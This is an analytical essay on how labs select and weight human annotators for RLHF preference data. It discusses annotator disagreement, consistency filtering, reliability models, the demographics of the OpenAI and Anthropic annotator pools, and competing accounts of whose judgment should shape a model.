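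Both groups preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the model had not simply learned the tastes of the people who trained it. But annotators chose the largest InstructGPT model over GPT-3 85% of the time, so the two groups could have had sizable differences in taste and still preferred InstructGPT at similar rates.

OpenAI's experiment with five groups of annotators tested reward models on the group left out of their training. It can't settle the question either, because all the annotators had passed the screening test. A better test would train one reward model on comparisons from screened annotators and another on the same number from unscreened annotators, then measure how well each predicts the preferences of both kinds of annotator.

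### Experts and crowdworkers on the same comparisons

In MultiPref, a public dataset, two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts labeled each of the 10,461 comparisons, so the two groups can be compared on the same items. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items when they could choose either response or a tie. This rate isn't comparable with the roughly 27% in other projects, which mostly counted two-way choices.

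Jha then looked at the 2,885 items on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The experts gave a different label from the crowdworkers on 23.6% of these, and the two groups named opposite winners on 9.2%. Noise alone would produce similar rates, even if both groups applied the same standards. Suppose everyone finds the right label two-thirds of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. Two people then agree half the time, as the experts did. When both pairs agree internally, they give different labels on about 20% of items and name opposite winners on up to 10%. This calculation assumes that crowdworkers are as noisy as experts, so it can't rule out a real difference between them.

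Jha ranked six language models in the same order using the experts' labels as using the crowdworkers'. Differences on individual items largely canceled out in the averages, though Jha estimates an 86% chance that the two sets of labels would rank ten models differently. Jha suspects that a reward model would be more sensitive to the choice of annotators because it learns from individual comparisons, but did not train one to test this.

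Jha tested three language models as judges, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. This may reflect a difference in taste, but it could also mean that the experts' labels were noisier, since any judge tends to agree less with noisier labels.

### When there is no single right answer

The noise model fails when annotators have different preferences. Suppose some careful annotators prefer brief answers and others prefer full ones, and the two groups make opposite choices on half the items. If the researchers prefer brief answers, a careful annotator who prefers full ones will match them 50% of the time, the same as someone who clicks at random. A test of agreement with the researchers would reject both. Asking both to repeat some comparisons a week later would distinguish them, because the careful annotator would make the same choices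 again.

Suppose that 40% of the pool prefers full answers. If the lab keeps everyone, a 60–40 split on the items where tastes conflict gives the brief answer a reward advantage of only about 0.4, and a more accurate full answer could still score higher. If the lab keeps only annotators who agree with its researchers, every label on those items favors the brief answer. Researcher agreement rises to 100% even though the annotators are no more careful, and the reward model learns a much larger advantage for brevity.

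The noise model also fails when annotators have no real preference. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had scored identical material more than once in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models. One annotator had rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which an annotator's scores for identical material differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and judged that in 25 of them the material gave the annotator no basis for a stable preference. That judgment is subjective, but it seems reasonable for exchanges like the "Hello" one.

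### Dropping inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested what happens when a lab keeps only its more consistent annotators. They used *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, using labels on which three language models agreed. For each annotator $a$ and theme $t$, they then calculated

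$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}^{\text{rand}}_{a}(t)]}$$

The ratio's numerator is the variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme. Its denominator is the variance expected from the same number of that annotator's ratings drawn at random. A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's ratings are no steadier within a theme than across themes.

They split the annotators at the median ratio and simulated a small labeling project by repeatedly drawing five annotators and recording whether most of them rated each prompt above 50. They did this with the whole pool, the more consistent half, and the less consistent half.

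The paper reports that 18.6% of majority verdicts flipped, but its appendix suggests a smaller effect. Using only the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts, or 11%. The 18.6% figure matches the total after adding the 11 prompts whose verdict changed when the researchers used only the less consistent half, but those changes come from removing the consistent annotators. The reported 13-point shift in average ratings is likewise the gap between the two halves, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

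An 11% change is still large. More consistent annotators rated prompts as more harmful, so removing the others would make an assistant trained on the data more cautious. This doesn't show that the stricter ratings are better.

The measure may also penalize careful judgment. *PluriHarms* deliberately includes prompts that range from benign to harmful, so an annotator who rates a harmless privacy question 5 and a request for help with stalking 95 has more varied ratings within one theme than someone who rates both 90. The dataset also favors prompts that people disagree about, so filtering would probably flip fewer verdicts in ordinary preference data.

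Removing inconsistent annotators may be the wrong remedy. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict inconsistency from age, education, politics, personality and other traits, and found almost no relationship. Of the variation their model left unexplained, about half came from differences between themes and about 11% from differences between people. The same person may answer consistently on self-harm and inconsistently on economic questions. They leave open whether filtering annotators by consistency would improve a reward model.

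### Filtering comparisons instead of people

Other recent experiments remove individual comparisons, whoever made them. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) kept only the comparisons in which a person's choice matched the scores of an existing reward model. A reward model trained on the filtered data gave better results when reinforcement learning had a light penalty for drifting from the starting model, but filtering made little difference with a heavier penalty.

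That comparison used less data for the filtered model, as Stiennon and colleagues' did. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), which describes a model that grades other models' answers, kept the amounts equal, comparing, for example, 20,000 items chosen at random with 20,000 chosen by a reward model. Filtering helped considerably on some datasets and much less on others, so the team decided separately for each dataset whether to filter it.

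*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared filtering by models alone with a procedure that also used human guidance. Reward models trained on data filtered only by models leveled off at about 74 to 75%, while those trained on data from the full procedure reached 83%. Human judgment evidently helped, though the full procedure also corrected labels instead of just removing them.

None of these three experiments tests whether a lab should remove particular annotators. They show that some comparisons can be worth dropping, but a filter that removes choices a model failed to predict may also remove the consistent preferences of a minority. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) lists the unclear link between annotation quality and how well the trained model performs as one of the main difficulties in managing preference data.

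### Keeping everyone and estimating reliability

Instead of deciding who stays, a lab can estimate how much to trust each annotator while it trains the reward model. One common approach uses the reliability number that multiplies the gap between two scores, written $\beta_j$ for annotator $j$:

$$P(A \succ B \mid j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_j (r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training estimates the rewards and the reliabilities together. If an annotator's choices usually fit the scores that the rest of the data supports, their $\beta_j$ rises, and each of their choices has more influence. When two responses have equal scores, a choice by an annotator with a $\beta$ of 2 pushes the scores apart eight times as hard as one by an annotator with a $\beta$ of 0.25, and a choice by an annotator with a $\beta$ of zero has no effect. The lab also has to fix the scale, for example by making the average $\beta$ equal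 1, because doubling every $\beta$ and halving every reward would leave the predictions unchanged.

Liu and colleagues point out that using a single number per person means assuming that person is equally reliable on every kind of prompt. A nurse may be an excellent judge of medical answers but a poor judge of code. Newer versions let $\beta$ vary with the type of prompt or the annotator's background, and some use it to assign comparisons to annotators.

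Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, used a related method from 1979. It estimates how likely each annotator is to give each possible label when the true label is the first response, the second or a tie. It infers the true labels from everyone's choices, uses them to re-estimate each annotator's probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The average reliability of MultiPref's 227 annotators was about 0.65, where 1 means always giving the inferred label.

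The researchers then trained assistants directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and gave more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agreed. They tested two small models, three training methods and two datasets. This weighting improved scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, in 10 of the 12 combinations. The gains were mostly one to three points, but were much larger where ordinary training had gone badly wrong. In one combination, the weighting raised the score from 43.7% to 46.6%, while dropping the least confident comparisons raised it to 45.2%. One of the two datasets did not identify its annotators, so the researchers treated each position in the list of labels as one person.

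The method keeps every annotator but drops some comparisons. It classified 29% of MultiPref's comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under equal weighting, and the researchers left ties out of training. Some of the improvement may therefore come from removing contested comparisons.

Estimating reliability this way requires no answer key from researchers, but it assumes that each comparison has a true answer. In the pool where 40% of annotators prefer full answers, the inferred answers would tend to follow the majority, and careful annotators in the minority would again look like people clicking at random. Personalized reward models avoid this by learning separate scores for individuals or groups. But they need enough comparisons from each person to distinguish an unusual taste from carelessness, and many annotators do too few. The lowest reliability scores in MultiPref belonged mainly to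 people who had labeled very little, and Huang and colleagues attribute those scores to the lack of data.

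## Who ends up in the annotator pool, and who is left out?

An English test, a country filter or a full-time schedule favors some groups of annotators over others, even though labs seldom set out to hire people of a particular age or background. In the pools that OpenAI and Anthropic documented between 2020 and 2022, most people had a degree and were under 45, and they came largely from the US, the Philippines and Bangladesh. The effect on the labels is harder to determine because the labs surveyed their annotators anonymously and could not connect anyone's background to their choices.

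### The documented pools

OpenAI surveyed the annotators on its 2020 summarization project and later those who worked on InstructGPT. Anthropic surveyed its select workers and the looser group of Mechanical Turk workers who mostly tried to provoke harmful responses. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (Saravanos, Zervoudakis and colleagues, 2021) reports on a larger sample from the pool Anthropic recruited from, 564 US workers surveyed in the winter of 2019–20. All had Masters status, at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 98% or more. They answered questions about hypothetical technology products and did no preference labeling.

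| Group | Respondents | Location or nationality | White | Age | Bachelor's degree or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk Masters, 2019–20 | 564 | All in the US | 85% | 17% were 30 or under | 51% |
| OpenAI summarization, 2020 | 21 | 45% American, 30% Filipino | 43% | 67% under 40 | 86% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 19 | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | 32% | 74% under 35 | 89% |
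| Anthropic general workers, 2022 | 115 | All in the US | 82% | 25% under 35 | 64% |
| Anthropic select workers, 2022 | 28 | Mechanical Turk half in the US | 68% | 46% under 35 | 71% |

(Anthropic's "college degree" may include two-year degrees. Counting those would raise the figure for the Mechanical Turk Masters to 63%.)

The InstructGPT nationality percentages fit just 18 answers, from four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. OpenAI had hired about 40 annotators, so more than half did not state a nationality, and Filipinos could have made up anywhere from 10% to 65% of the team. No respondent held a doctorate.

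The ethnicity figures are even rougher. More than half of the InstructGPT respondents described themselves as Southeast Asian, but only four gave a Southeast Asian nationality. The published list of options has no South Asian category, so the Bangladeshi respondents probably picked the nearest one.

Anthropic's survey of its select workers is more complete, since 28 of around 30 people answered. Only 11% of the select workers were 45 or older, compared with about 39% of the general workers, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. Anthropic had chosen the Mechanical Turk half of the select group for their output and writing, while the other half came from Upwork. Bai and colleagues do not report the two halves separately, so either the selection or the change of platform could explain the difference.

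A survey that counts each annotator once is a poor guide to who produced the labels. Anthropic's select workers from Mechanical Turk did far more comparisons than those from Upwork, so the only Black respondent among the select workers could account for about 1% of the group's comparisons or more than 5%, depending on which platform that person came from.

### How ordinary criteria shape a pool

At least 96% of OpenAI's data for InstructGPT was in English, so it needed annotators who read English well. The pool still included people from outside rich English-speaking countries, such as the Filipino and Bangladeshi respondents. But people who read and write English well enough to judge long answers, especially as a second language, tend to have spent many years in school. Of the 19 InstructGPT respondents, 17 had a degree, a far higher share than in any of their home countries. The freelancers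 who applied may already have been unusually well educated, so the screening test may not be the only reason so many respondents had degrees.

A few of the prompts were in languages other than English, including Swahili, Vietnamese and Tibetan. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge, but they sometimes used a translation service for simple requests in languages they did not speak. A translation can show whether an answer is correct, but it loses much of what a native speaker would notice about tone or politeness.

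Country filters have a more direct effect, because they exclude everyone who lives elsewhere, even people with excellent English. Anthropic limited its Mechanical Turk recruitment to the US, while in the same year only three of the 18 annotators for OpenAI's InstructGPT who gave a nationality were American. The two companies trained similar assistants using judgments of helpfulness from very different groups of people.

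OpenAI also tried to get annotators to judge from an international perspective, instructing them not to assume that "football" means American football or that "the president" means the US president. An annotator in Ohio can follow that rule when a prompt uses one of those words, but the rule is less likely to help with an assumption that nobody involved has noticed.

Platform status mainly selects people with time to build a record. Only 3% of the Mechanical Turk Masters surveyed by Saravanos and colleagues were 25 or younger. About 5% were Black, compared with roughly one in eight American adults. Without a matching sample of workers who lacked Masters status, we can't tell whether the status requirement caused this or the site's American workforce already had this makeup.

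Vendors have increasingly required degrees as they have moved toward specialists, so current pools probably contain many more people with doctorates than InstructGPT's did. When annotators are judging whether a reply is too long or too formal, requiring a degree simply excludes most American adults, who don't have a bachelor's degree.

Working hours exclude a different set of people. OpenAI's InstructGPT annotators worked full-time on the task, and Anthropic considered only its most prolific Mechanical Turk workers for its select group. Full-time contract work that ends with the project suits people without a permanent job or small children to look after. Only one InstructGPT respondent was 55 or older, and none of Anthropic's select workers were.

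The same pay attracts different people in different countries. An offer of $15 an hour is less than many American warehouse workers earn, but more than many people in Manila or Dhaka earn in a day. A lab that offers one rate worldwide will attract a wider range of applicants in poorer countries, including people with good professional jobs. Vendors that set rates by country, as Outlier does, keep costs down but may lose those applicants.

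Paying by the task rewards fast readers. Stiennon and colleagues paid by the hour, which protects slower readers, but they also required new annotators to meet a minimum speed. Someone with dyslexia, or a careful reader working in a third language, could make the same choices as the researchers and still be too slow to qualify.

Some people can't take the work even if they would pass every test. If a vendor pays only through a bank or payment service that doesn't operate in a country, people living there can't be paid. Identity checks like Outlier's may also exclude people who lack current identity documents or are unwilling to provide biometric data. A survey of annotators can't measure how many people are excluded in these ways, because it reaches only those who got in.

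### How an agreement test narrows opinion

Tests of agreement with researchers can narrow a pool even when the lab chooses nearly all the items well. Suppose a lab gives applicants ten comparisons and admits those who match the researchers on at least nine. Every applicant has a 90% chance of matching on each of nine items. The tenth is a matter of opinion, such as whether an assistant should add a moral caution to a question about a legal but controversial activity. Sixty percent of applicants share the researchers' view and always match them on this item, while the other 40% never do.

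Applicants who share the view can afford one mistake on the other nine items. Applicants who don't share it have already used up their one permitted mistake, so they need all nine:

$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{shares view}) = 0.9^9 + 9(0.9^8)(0.1) = 0.77$$

$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{does not}) = 0.9^9 = 0.39$$

Applicants who share the view pass twice as often as those who don't, although the two groups are equally careful on everything else. Out of 1,000 applicants, about 465 of the 600 who share it pass, along with 155 of the 400 who don't. Those who share the view therefore make up 60% of applicants but 75% of those admitted.

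The pass mark affects the result more than one might expect, and repeating the test compounds it:

| Test | Pass rate if they share the view | Pass rate if they don't | Share of admitted annotators who hold the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 out of 10 | 95% | 77% | 65% |
| 9 out of 10 | 77% | 39% | 75% |
| 10 out of 10 | 39% | 0% | 100% |
| 9 out of 10 on two separate tests, each with one such item | 60% | 15% | 86% |

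If two of the ten items depended on the same opinion, nobody who disagreed with the researchers about it could score nine, so everyone admitted would share the researchers' view.

The narrowing also affects the reward model, which would score the researchers' preferred response about 1.1 higher than the alternative, instead of the 0.4 that a 60:40 split produces.

The same arithmetic applies when the item has a right answer. If 60% of applicants know that a hot rinse shrinks wool, the test raises that share to 75% among those who pass, which is what the lab wants. So the effect is harmful only when the researchers' answer is one of several reasonable ones, and researchers who all agree will have trouble noticing this.

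Using only items on which the researchers are unanimous, as Meta's team did for its ten screening questions, doesn't solve the problem, because four colleagues can agree on a question that divides everyone else. A panel with more varied opinions would catch more of these items. The lab could also look at the applicants' results. In the example, people who do well on the rest of the test match the researchers about 90% of the time on nine items and 60% of the time on the tenth. The tenth item might just be hard, but reading a few dozen written explanations should show whether people misread it or disagreed with it. The lab can then keep the item for information and leave it out of the score.

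### Do different groups judge differently?

Data from the three projects in the table that collected preferences can't settle this, because their surveys were anonymous and nobody can compare the choices of Filipino and American annotators. Even if the InstructGPT survey had included names, the comparison would be between four people and three, and any difference could easily reflect individual taste.

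OpenAI's experiment with five groups of annotators doesn't settle the question of differences between countries either, because Ouyang and colleagues do not say how they formed the groups. If each group contained a mix of nationalities, every reward model would have learned from annotators of the same nationalities as the people in the left-out group, and the experiment would provide little evidence about those differences.

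The evidence is better on whether groups differ in how carefully they work. Saravanos and colleagues checked the attention of 564 workers in three ways. They included statements with obvious answers, such as whether the person would rather eat fruit than paper, asked workers whether they had paid enough attention, and measured how fast they finished. About 22% failed at least one check, mostly because they did not "strongly agree" that they had been attentive. Passing all the checks had a correlation of 0.03 with age, 0.05 with income and −0.06 with race, compared with 0.22 for prior experience of the technology in question.

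Ghafouri and colleagues similarly found that age, education and politics barely predicted how consistently people rated harmful prompts. Both results weaken the argument that a narrow pool is more careful, although the Mechanical Turk study included only people who had already passed strict filters. Neither result shows that different groups prefer the same answers, since two groups can be equally attentive and consistent while one prefers frank replies and the other tactful ones.

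The makeup of the annotator pool would affect results more on some prompts than on others. Suppose Americans choose the more cautious of two responses 10 percentage points more often than everyone else. Replacing a pool that is 17% American with one that is 45% American would raise the overall rate of cautious choices by 2.8 points, which few users would notice. On a question about gun ownership, the gap might be 50 points, and the same change would shift the result by 14 points.

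OpenAI's annotators marked only 7.7% of the reward model's training prompts as asking for opinionated content and 1.1% as asking for a moral judgment. If that 1.1% rate held for all 33,207 prompts, about 365 called for a moral judgment, or about nine per annotator. Most comparisons concerned stories, summaries, rewrites and factual questions, on which people from different countries probably agree more. What a reward model learns about moral questions from so few examples would also depend heavily on which annotators happened to receive them.

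### What the law allowed and what labs disclose

Ouyang and colleagues do not name the law that kept them from hiring by demographic criteria. Even under such a law, they could have advertised in more places or dropped a screening criterion that excluded people unnecessarily.

Ouyang and colleagues also suggest a remedy that doesn't depend on hiring. When a text disproportionately affects a minority group, a lab might give more weight to annotators from that group. The lab would need to know which annotators belong to the group, which it can't learn from an anonymous survey. It would have to ask people to link their background to their labels, and some would understandably refuse. Stiennon and colleagues had already argued in 2020 that, as training moves to tasks where people disagree, the pool should include members of the groups a model affects. Whether a pool like InstructGPT's can be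 justified anyway depends on what the annotators' judgments are used for.

Labs have since become less open about who their annotators are. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed three years of public documents on six model families, including OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. One of its ten questions was how each developer hired, selected and prepared annotators, including how many it used and whether it sought particular demographics. The documents mostly explained the form of the preference data, with limited detail on how developers chose and trained annotators or how the annotators' backgrounds might have influenced the data. Chalkidis criticizes recent work in particular for not disclosing how developers collected human feedback.

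The search may have missed some information, because Chalkidis notes that details sometimes sit in the appendices of 100-page documents. The tables on InstructGPT's and Anthropic's workers come from two 2022 papers by the developers, which Chalkidis lists as the main documentation for GPT-3.5 and the first Claude. Readers can't assume that the same pools judge current models' answers, especially now that labs buy more work from specialists.

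Labs have reasons to keep some of this private, since details about annotators could reveal which vendors a lab uses or what skills it is trying to improve. A table showing the share of comparisons by annotators' country, age group and education would reveal much less, and it would be more informative than the 2022 surveys because it would count labels instead of people. A lab that recruits on Prolific could produce this table with little effort from the profiles the platform supplies.

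## What could justify a lab's choice of whose judgment counts?

Whether a lab has chosen the right annotators depends on what it wants their judgments for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible roles. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may give the designers evidence about something, such as a medical fact or the public's views. Or they may have authority to decide, as representatives of the public.

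*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) has a good case for comparing these roles. A user writes that they feel tired and have trouble concentrating. One answer tells them to see a doctor now, because they may have depression, diabetes or even a brain tumor. A gentler answer also tells them to see a doctor, and adds that the doctor will surely make them feel better soon. The frank answer names real possibilities but may terrify someone who only needs sleep. The gentler one promises a recovery that nobody can guarantee. Choosing between them takes some medical knowledge, some sense of how people react to bad news, and a view on how much worry is worth causing to catch a rare illness.

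### Coyne's three accounts

If annotators extend the designers' judgment, they should pick the answer that the designers would pick, and the designers can overrule any label they dislike. The lab would then hire people who reproduce its choices and drop those who often disagree with them. Coyne suggests that an instruction based on this view would ask which answer best fits company policy.

If annotators supply evidence, their choices give the designers a reason to change their minds. Whom to ask then depends on the question. Doctors can judge whether tiredness can be a sign of diabetes, but to learn whether most people would find the mention of a tumor needlessly frightening, the lab needs a sample of the public or people who are unusually good at predicting public reactions.

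If annotators have authority, their decision gives the lab a reason to act even if the lab thinks they are wrong. Coyne calls such a group a "mini-legislature". He argues that its members must be a random or representative sample of the population, and that the lab probably also has to consent to their authority. If the lab first removes everyone who disagrees with its researchers, the group loses the independence its authority depends on.

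Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators prefer the gentle answer. The accounts imply different readings of that result:

| Role of annotators | Whom to select | How to test them | What the 60–40 split means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who choose as the designers would | Agreement with the designers' labels or with one another | Some annotators misread what the designers want |
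| Give evidence about facts | People with the relevant knowledge | Agreement with one another | Some annotators are wrong, probably the 40 if most are competent |
| Give evidence about community views | A representative sample, or good judges of public opinion | Neither kind of agreement | Opinion is divided, and the reward model should learn how divided |
| Exercise authority | A random or representative sample | Neither kind of agreement | The gentle answer wins under majority rule, though fairness may call for a different rule |

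Coyne seems too quick to treat tests against the designers' gold labels as a clear sign that annotators are there to extend the designers' judgment. Some gold items test plain knowledge, and a lab that used annotators as a mini-legislature would still need to screen out people who click at random.

A lab can sometimes combine the roles. Coyne thinks evidence and authority fit together best. He compares annotators to a jury, whose verdict people accept both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are chosen at random. He considers authority and extension inconsistent.

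### The argument for researcher agreement

A lab could defend selecting annotators who agree with its researchers as follows:

1. The lab answers for what its model says.
2. The lab wrote the standard for a good answer.
3. Annotators apply that standard to far more cases than the lab could judge itself.
4. So the lab should pick annotators who reproduce its judgments.

The lab is responsible for its model, and Coyne counts this in favor of the extension account. If annotators only stand in for the designers, the designers remain fully responsible, whereas the other accounts give them some excuse for not correcting a bad label. He adds that a company has a property interest and a reputational interest in how its product talks to people. These are good reasons to let researchers decide whether the assistant sounds excited or neutral, but weaker reasons to let them decide what it tells someone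 who may be ill. A lab that expects blame for a missed diagnosis should want annotators who are good at foreseeing one, probably doctors.

The lab's right to decide also depends on whether users can go elsewhere. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) argue that an assistant that refuses to buy meat doesn't coerce a user who can easily switch to another assistant or buy the meat in person, just as a vegan supermarket doesn't coerce its customers. The refusal could become coercive if people had to use that assistant to shop. A lab with many competitors can therefore claim more freedom to impose its own taste. But this defense works best when users notice what the assistant has withheld, and the tired user who gets the gentle answer has no reason to look for a franker one.

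The lab wrote only part of the standard. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations rank truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks, and allow few exceptions in high-stakes areas such as medicine. For the tired user, truthfulness and harmlessness conflict, because the frank answer is more truthful but may cause psychological harm, which the instructions count as harm. They tell annotators to rank lower whichever answer is more likely to hurt the user, to mark a tie if that is unclear, and finally to use their best judgment. The rest of the standard is the researchers' unwritten judgment, and researchers also disagree, as they did on about a quarter of OpenAI's summaries.

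Steingrüber and Baum support the idea that annotators merely apply a standard. They describe RLHF as a technique for building norms into a model, and say that people mistake it for a way of choosing the norms. Experts or the public could settle the norms beforehand, and annotators would then apply them.

Buyl and colleagues tested how much a set of written principles leaves for annotators to decide. They took 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that gathers public input on how a model should behave. Using pairs of responses from Anthropic's harmlessness data and from Peking University's safety data, they asked GPT-4o which response each principle favored, if either. In 15 to 20% of the pairs, at least two principles favored different responses. In many others, no principle favored either one. Annotators had to settle all of these cases themselves.

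Even where the principles favored only one response, annotators chose the other in 28.9% of Anthropic's pairs and in 14 to 20% of Peking University's. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is harsh, because the annotators had worked from different principles and GPT-4o may have misapplied the ones it was given. Annotators who found the right answer 84% of the time, as OpenAI's summarization researchers seem to have done, would contradict a correct consensus in 16% of cases. The Peking University figures could therefore be ordinary noise, though Anthropic's is harder to explain that way. The conflicts between principles are stronger evidence, although their number depends on which principles the researchers chose.

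This weakens the third premise but doesn't refute the conclusion. If someone has to weigh frankness against reassurance, a lab may want people who weigh them the way it does. But the lab can no longer describe the agreement test as only a check on whether applicants can follow instructions, because it also uses the test to choose whose discretion shapes the model.

Coyne points out another gap in the argument for choosing annotators who agree with the researchers. Designers may want the model's answers to match something other than their own opinions. If OpenAI's researchers want correct medical answers, they should hire people who know medicine, including people who would often correct the researchers. The argument is therefore strongest for tone, format and company policy, where the goal is to match the lab's preferences.

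### Mixed aims and responsibility

Coyne mainly criticizes existing projects for mixing conflicting aims. A lab that wants to learn community standards, for example, defeats its purpose if it removes annotators who disagree with its designers. He sees a milder case in Anthropic's 2022 project, where researchers relied on annotators' own judgment but discussed hard cases with them on Slack. He acknowledges that the channel may have been necessary to run the project.

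Vague instructions can mix the aims within a single dataset. OpenAI told its annotators to check that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, but did not make clear whose standards to use. Faced with the tired user, one annotator might ask what OpenAI would want, another might follow their own conscience, and a third might guess at public opinion. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why annotators often disagree, but he offers no experiment. A lab could test the idea cheaply by giving similar annotators the same comparisons with differently worded questions.

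Coyne is most concerned about labs that misdescribe who decided. Suppose the tired user has diabetes, receives the gentle answer and puts off seeing a doctor. The lab could say that people preferred that answer. But if its researchers had selected those people for agreeing with them, coached them and overruled them, the lab would still bear most of the responsibility. Coyne calls this apparent transfer of blame "responsibility laundering". The phrase "human preferences" makes the transfer easier because it doesn't specify which humans. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) similarly criticizes the term "aggregate preference", which in practice means whichever preferences labs happened to sample with their annotation budgets.

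This charge does not fit the InstructGPT paper well. In a section titled "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues say that they aligned the model to their labelers' preferences and their own, and by proxy to OpenAI's. They add that customers influenced the result through their prompts but represented neither all users nor everyone the model affects. OpenAI had chosen those customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues also warn that customers may not want what is best for their users, since a company may want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible. They say they are not claiming that any of these groups is "the right source of preferences".

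Coyne quotes the sentence about the researchers' preferences as evidence that InstructGPT's annotators were extending the designers' judgment. But just before that sentence, Ouyang and colleagues caution that the labelers' own preferences also shaped the model. They did not try to separate these influences.

Their candor means they did not misdescribe the choice, but it does not justify it. The tired user could read the whole section and still ask why a few dozen contractors and their supervisors should decide how frankly an assistant discusses illness. Ouyang and colleagues say their goal was to show that a model can be aligned to a particular group for a particular purpose. That is a reasonable defense of a research project, but a weaker defense of a product that millions of people use.

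### Rival answers

Coyne recommends representative sampling for political controversies, where he thinks developers should seek binding input from the public. Steingrüber and Baum explain its appeal: nobody can prove how much worry a rare illness is worth, so a lab can't justify its answer by showing it is correct, but giving everyone affected a say might justify it.

Some advocates also argue that large groups judge better. If each annotator has a 60% chance of being right and they decide independently, a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum note that the calculation also assumes there is a right answer, and doubt about that was the reason for holding a vote. A lab could apply the same reasoning to a large group of experts.

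A fair vote can also produce a bad result. If 95 of 100 tired people only need rest, most may prefer the gentle answer, and the five who are ill are harmed. The unstable ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues found point to a more basic problem. If people have no real preference about how an assistant should mention brain tumors, a larger sample would measure their guesses more precisely but would not give the lab a mandate to follow them.

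**Giving affected groups more weight.** One argument for Ouyang and colleagues' proposal is that people who have lived with depression may notice harm in the frank answer that others miss. Coyne describes jury learning, a system by Gordon and colleagues (2022) in which a developer chooses which groups decide and in what proportions.

The difficulty is that someone must decide who is affected and by how much, and the lab will usually be the one to do it. People with undiagnosed diabetes have the most at stake in the tired user's case, and nobody can recruit them as a group. Heavy weights also make a small group's individual quirks matter more. Suppose 4 of 40 annotators belong to the group and each of their votes counts five times. They then hold 36% of the total weight, and the result is only as precise as an unweighted vote of about 23 people:

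$$\frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{56^2}{136} \approx 23$$

In a project like InstructGPT, where most comparisons had one annotator, weighting can't help with an item that nobody from the group has judged.

For some questions, credentialed experts are the obvious judges, such as doctors on whether tiredness can signal diabetes. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), a panel of physicians judged whether models' answers to clinical questions were correct, and their combined ratings settled most of the labels.

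Doctors agree much less about what makes a good reply to a distressed person. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 model responses to mental health prompts on eight factors. Their consistency, measured by intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as the minimum. This statistic is near 1 when raters score the same response alike and near 0 when scores depend mostly on who is rating. It can be low simply because the responses are similar in quality, but here each psychiatrist had a coherent clinical philosophy that led to systematically different ratings. A lab that hired one of them would get that person's philosophy along with the expertise, and averaging all three might produce a view that none of them holds.

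*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) describes a milder version of the problem. Three experts mostly agreed but sometimes reasonably differed, and the researchers concluded against treating expert labels as ground truth.

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into parts and choosing annotators for each one. For the tired user, doctors could check the list of causes and the promise of a quick recovery. A sample of the public could say whether mentioning a tumor is frightening, and the lab could set the style. A representative group would decide how much worry is acceptable.

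There is some evidence that raters agree more on some parts of a judgment than on others. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support responses. Their kappa was 0.80 for how well a response soothed the user, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsement, though the last figure is very uncertain (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64). A lab that asked only for an overall preference would miss these differences.

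Separate pools cost more, and somebody has to decide which pool gets which question. Coyne thinks the public should decide whether an assistant says who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuses to answer, although he accepts that the question has a factual answer. A representative group could then vote to withhold a plain fact. Someone who sees the choice as a question of accuracy would send it to a different pool.

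The harder problem is combining the results. Suppose the doctors' reward model scores the frank answer 1 point higher, and the public's scores the gentle answer 2 points higher. If the doctors' model has weight $w$ and the public's has weight $1-w$, the frank answer wins only when

$$w - 2(1-w) > 0, \quad \text{so } w > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Whoever sets $w$ decides what the tired user reads. Coyne acknowledges the problem and replies that a single overall label also contains weights, which nobody can see. He adds that a lab can ask whether evidence, public authority or its own judgment should settle the weights. The lab would still choose among those three.

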